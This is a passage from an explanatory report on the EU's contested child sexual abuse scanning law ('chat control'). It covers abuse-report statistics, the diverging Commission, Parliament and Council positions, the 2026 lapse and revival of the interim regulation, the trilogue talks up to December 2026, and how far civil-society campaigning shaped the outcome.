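- Denmark received 10,918 reports in 2024 and opened 2,097 cases, about one for every five reports. In 2022 it had opened 2,474 cases from only 7,556 reports.
- Austria received 18,276 reports in 2024 and identified six children through reports from the American clearing house. In 2023 it had identified 13.
- Sweden counted 95 convictions linked to the clearing house's reports in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Convictions often come years after the report, so the figures for a single year say little about that year's reports.

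In Denmark the number of reports rose by almost half in two years while the number of new cases fell. This fits the alliance's view that more reports don't automatically mean more investigations, although the police may also have had too few staff to follow them up. In 2023 Swedish police ran a national operation to work through a backlog of reports they had not prioritised, some from as far back as 2018.

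The number of identified children is small compared with the number of reports, but each identification may have ended serious abuse. The Commission rejected any numerical standard for how many rescued children would justify scanning. It inferred that reports had helped to identify a significant number of victims, but conceded that it could not calculate how many, because most countries do not record how an investigation began. Germany's total of 19,344 child victims in 2024, for instance, includes cases with no connection to the internet. The Commission also found no clear link in the data between reports and convictions, and considered the data insufficient to settle whether the scanning was proportionate.

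The detectives' union had warned that without a legal basis for scanning private messages, reports would come mostly from users' complaints and public content. But Meister (2026) writes in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the BKA was still receiving more than 10,000 reports a month after the interim regulation lapsed in 2026, and concludes that the lapse changed nothing. The monthly average in 2024 was about 17,000, though, so the number of reports may have fallen considerably. The total also doesn't show how many reports came from private messages or how many were useful to investigators.

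## What has become of the law?

More than four years after the Commission's proposal, the EU has not passed the CSA Regulation. Providers still scan messages voluntarily under temporary rules, which lapsed in April 2026 and took effect again in July. The main dispute over the Regulation is now whether it should permanently allow voluntary scanning.

### The permanent law: from compulsory to voluntary scanning

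The European Parliament settled its position in November 2023. According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, it kept compulsory detection orders, but only a court could issue them, and only against users already linked to child sexual abuse. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026), an overview by the anoni.net community, describes the orders as temporary and a last resort. Parliament also rejected the scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages. Parliament's position was close to what Digitalcourage and its allies wanted, because it required suspicion before a search.

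The Council took two years longer. It needs a qualified majority of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries can block a law. In June 2024 Belgium, which then chaired the Council, cancelled a vote on a compromise because too few governments supported it. In early 2025 Poland suggested making scanning voluntary, but too many governments still wanted compulsory orders. Later that year Denmark proposed compulsory scanning again and planned a vote for October.

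Germany, which has nearly a fifth of the EU's population, then announced that it would not support untargeted chat control. Denmark dropped the vote and, soon afterwards, the compulsory orders. A leaked German diplomatic cable, *COREPER Meeting 5 November 2025* (2025), records that the member states' ambassadors broadly supported the new course and that none opposed it. It also records that the Commission thanked everyone who had tried to achieve "a different and better outcome".

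The Council approved its position on 26 November 2025, as Agence Europe's *Online child sexual abuse material* (2025) reported. It kept the risk assessments, the removal orders and the EU Centre but left out detection orders, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*. In their place, the temporary permission for voluntary scanning would become permanent. The three versions compare as follows:

| | Commission, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Council, 2025 |
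|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning of private messages | Compulsory under an order, for a whole service or part of it | Compulsory under a court order, for suspects | Voluntary, for all users |
| End-to-end encrypted services | Included | Excluded | No duty to scan |
| New material | Included | Included | Included |
| Grooming | Included | Excluded | Included |
| Age checks | Messengers with a risk of grooming, and app stores | Pornography sites | Services with a risk of grooming, and app stores |

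Critics did not regard the Council's text as a victory. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes the writer Ken Macon, who argued that the text would reward or penalise services depending on whether they scanned, and so turn voluntary scanning into a business expectation. His argument has some merit, because providers would still have to reduce the risks they found, and scanning is an obvious way to show that they had tried. But providers could still refuse to scan, which they could not have done under an order. The text also kept the age checks, which critics fear will end anonymous use of messengers.

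The Commission was unhappy for the opposite reason. Paulic reported that Magnus Brunner, Johansson's successor as home affairs commissioner, told a parliamentary committee in December 2025 that the Council's position was disappointingly weak and that he preferred Parliament's.

### The interim regulation: lapse and revival

The interim regulation dates from July 2021. EU privacy rules had begun to cover webmail and messengers a few months earlier, so providers that had scanned for years needed an exemption to continue. The regulation was meant to last until August 2024, as the permanent law was expected to be ready by then. In 2024 the EU extended it to 3 April 2026, and in December 2025 the Commission proposed two more years.

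In March 2026 Parliament first voted against the automated assessment of unknown material, by a majority of one, according to a statement by Breyer that Tsai quotes. On 26 March it rejected the whole extension by 311 votes to 228, eucrim reports. The totals don't show how many of the 311 opposed all untargeted scanning and how many thought the narrowed text was too weak to be worth passing. The exemption expired on 3 April.

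Large technology companies carried on scanning anyway, according to Meister's *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (2026). Meister considers this illegal from April at the latest and points to a Google statement reaffirming its commitment to child safety. The number of reports reaching the BKA may have dropped during these months, but if the main providers never stopped scanning, the lapse can hardly have caused the drop. The months without a legal basis also don't show what would happen without scanning.

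In June the governments looked for a way to bring the exemption back, as Euronews' *EU countries consider risky move to revive message-scanning regime* (2026) reported. They used the rules of the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. At first reading, which includes the March vote, Parliament decides by a majority of the votes cast. The Council can then adopt its own position and send it back for a second reading, where Parliament can reject or amend it only with an absolute majority of its members. European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026), its press release on the vote of 9 July, gives this threshold as 360. If opponents don't reach it, the Council's text stands, so every member who abstains or stays away helps the Council. The 311 votes that defeated the extension in March would have been 49 short.

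A majority of the members of the European Parliament who voted in July opposed the text, but it still became law, according to Netzwoche's *EU-Parlament bringt Chatkontrolle zurück* (2025), which the Swiss magazine updated after the vote. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, attributes the result to a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola. The procedure was lawful, but opponents had some reason to feel cheated by the result.

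They won one change. According to the European Parliament, the required 360 members agreed to exempt end-to-end encrypted messages, including those to which such encryption "will be applied". This barely affects current scanning, which can't reach such messages anyway. The words "will be" matter more because they cover a photo still on the father's phone that the messenger is about to encrypt, which is where client-side scanning would take place.

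The governments accepted the change and adopted the law on 23 July, exempting encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, as Euronews reported in *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The new Regulation (EU) 2026/1881 runs until 3 April 2028. From 1 February 2027, providers that scan must publish their numbers of hits, error rates and false positives, according to Alexandersson's *Chat Control 2* (2026), an article on the Swedish campaign site Femte juli. The Commission must present its evaluation in February 2028. If all providers measure errors the same way, the figures could settle some of the disputes their earlier reports left open.

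### Where the negotiations stand

The trilogue, the closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission, began with a short meeting on 9 December 2025. By late May 2026 the three institutions had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted content out of the permanent law. Meister, whose news site netzpolitik.org has long opposed chat control, said this would be a great success if it lasted.

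Parliament, which critics of surveillance tend to support, still wants compulsory searches, while the Council opposes compulsion but wants providers to remain free to search everyone. Suppose the father sends the beach photo through an email service without end-to-end encryption. Under the Council's version, the provider may run a classifier over it, as it may today. Under the version Parliament's negotiators now defend, nobody searches the father's messages unless a judge has approved a search directed at him. Even then, the software would look only for known material, so it would not flag a photo taken that morning. The negotiators' position is stricter than Parliament's in 2023, which still allowed searches for new material.

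The governments had "clear doubts" that targeted orders would be useful, according to documents that Meister published in June. If the police already suspect someone, they can demand that person's data from the provider and examine it themselves, so targeted orders would add little in many cases. But that doesn't justify searching everyone else. The Council's legal service again rejected the presidency's proposal because it still involved a general search of private communication, though it saw no problem with voluntary scanning of public content.

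Governments also disagree with one another. France and Hungary wanted voluntary scanning to cover as much as possible, while Italy, Poland and Austria remained critical. Meister reported that Germany favoured extensive scanning in these closed meetings, despite its public refusal the previous October. The two positions are compatible only if the refusal applied to compulsory scanning alone, which the government's public statements had not made clear.

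The sixth round, on 29 September, settled the EU Centre's tasks but not the scanning of private messages. Ireland, which chairs the Council in the second half of 2026, had proposed that providers draw up "search plans". *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (Rudl, 2026) reports that these would apparently set out the technology a provider uses and its safeguards against errors. Even the German negotiators did not know what the term meant and had opposed it beforehand. A search could target "specific parts" of a service or, where possible, individual users. The Council also insisted that the amount of abuse material found not fall below the current level. This is hard to reconcile with Parliament's position, because a search limited to suspects will almost certainly find less.

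The presidency's note on the round, which *Chat Control 2* (Alexandersson, 2026) summarised on 28 October, helps to explain the deadlock. Ireland had no mandate from the other governments to accept targeted orders for private messages. Some governments opposed orders against specific users, and others opposed orders that would lead to indiscriminate scanning.

A German cable of 18 November gives the most detailed account of the countries' positions. At least nine wanted providers to be allowed to search for known material, new material and grooming, several others wanted to allow searches for known and new material, and some only for known material, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*. France refused to give up searches for grooming and argued that the governments had already made their concession by dropping encrypted content. Spain's representative said that Spanish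 organisations had found more than 1,000 abuse videos on TikTok. The example shows the scale of the problem, but it is an awkward argument for scanning private chats if the organisations could find the videos without access to any.

The cable also says that Ireland had reached compromises with Javier Zarzalejos, the Spanish conservative who leads Parliament's team, but that the other political groups' negotiators refused to support them. The presidency was therefore thinking of going directly to the group leaders. Rudl reported on 26 November that it denied having contacted them. Markéta Gregorová, the Pirate Party member who negotiates for the Greens, was worried by the plan. She defended the team's firmness because she believed no court would uphold a text that allowed mass surveillance. The Commission, which had preferred Parliament's position a year earlier, now called the negotiators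 extremely unyielding. It had wanted compulsory orders, but it also wants voluntary scanning to continue.

Ireland hopes to finish at the next round, on 8 December 2026. Alexandersson (2026) gives a reason for the hurry in *Chat Control*. Lithuania, which takes over the presidency in January, has reportedly said it will spend no energy on the file. This comes from a single unnamed source in Brussels, who also said governments were discussing whether to abandon the rest of the law if they could make voluntary scanning permanent.

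Days before the meeting, the encryption question reopened. According to Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, a leaked document that the French outlet Contexte published on 1 December showed that Ireland wanted to remove the explicit protection of encrypted communication from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. Without that protection, a provider could argue that its permission to scan extends to photos it has not yet encrypted. Signal could still refuse to scan voluntarily, but Reuter wrote that broader detection orders were also under discussion.

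Both camps applied pressure in the last week. Nearly 600 scientists signed an open letter against indiscriminate scanning, according to *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (Breyer, 2026). *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law* (O’Keeffe, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse material and has it removed, told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk unless the sides agreed "without delay". The member states' ambassadors discussed the mandate on 2 December, but Reuter reported no result that evening and considered a deal on 8 December far from certain. If the talks fail, voluntary scanning remains lawful until April 2028 under the interim rules.

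### How much did the campaign change?

Germany's refusal in October 2025, which ended the Danish plan, is the best evidence for the campaign's influence. Digitalcourage and its allies had spent three years appealing to German politicians, including with the call of 2022 and the Berlin protest of 2023. netzpolitik.org headlined its report "Protest wirkt" ("Protest works"). The timing supports this, but the government also had other reasons to refuse. The Council's lawyers had warned in 2023 that the law might fail in court, and Signal had threatened to leave the country. Public pressure plausibly made these warnings harder to ignore. It is impossible to tell how much of that pressure came from Digitalcourage, because it worked in an alliance and many other groups, companies and scientists made the same case.

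Parliament's 2023 position is weaker evidence of the alliance's influence. It resembles the alliance's demands, but it also follows closely from the legal opinion of that April, and members such as Gregorová independently opposed surveillance.

Breyer (2026), in *Chat Control 2.0 Trilogue Update*, thanked civil society and Parliament's negotiators for preventing a deal in September 2026. Pressure from the campaign may have helped the negotiators hold firm, but a deal would have been difficult even without it, because the presidency had no mandate to accept their terms. In July, when the governments needed only to keep opponents below 360 votes, the campaign could not stop the return of untargeted scanning.

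In an open letter of 1 December, the alliance reminded German Justice Minister Stefanie Hubig, a Social Democrat, that the government had ruled out untargeted chat control the year before, and asked her to make sure that Germany votes against it. According to the letter, the conservative-led interior ministry has been arguing for voluntary untargeted scanning in the negotiations. Konstantin Macher, a former Digitalcourage spokesman who now speaks for Digitale Gesellschaft, called the idea of combining voluntary scanning with detection orders "ridiculous", arguing that adding targeted measures to mass surveillance is no compromise between the two.
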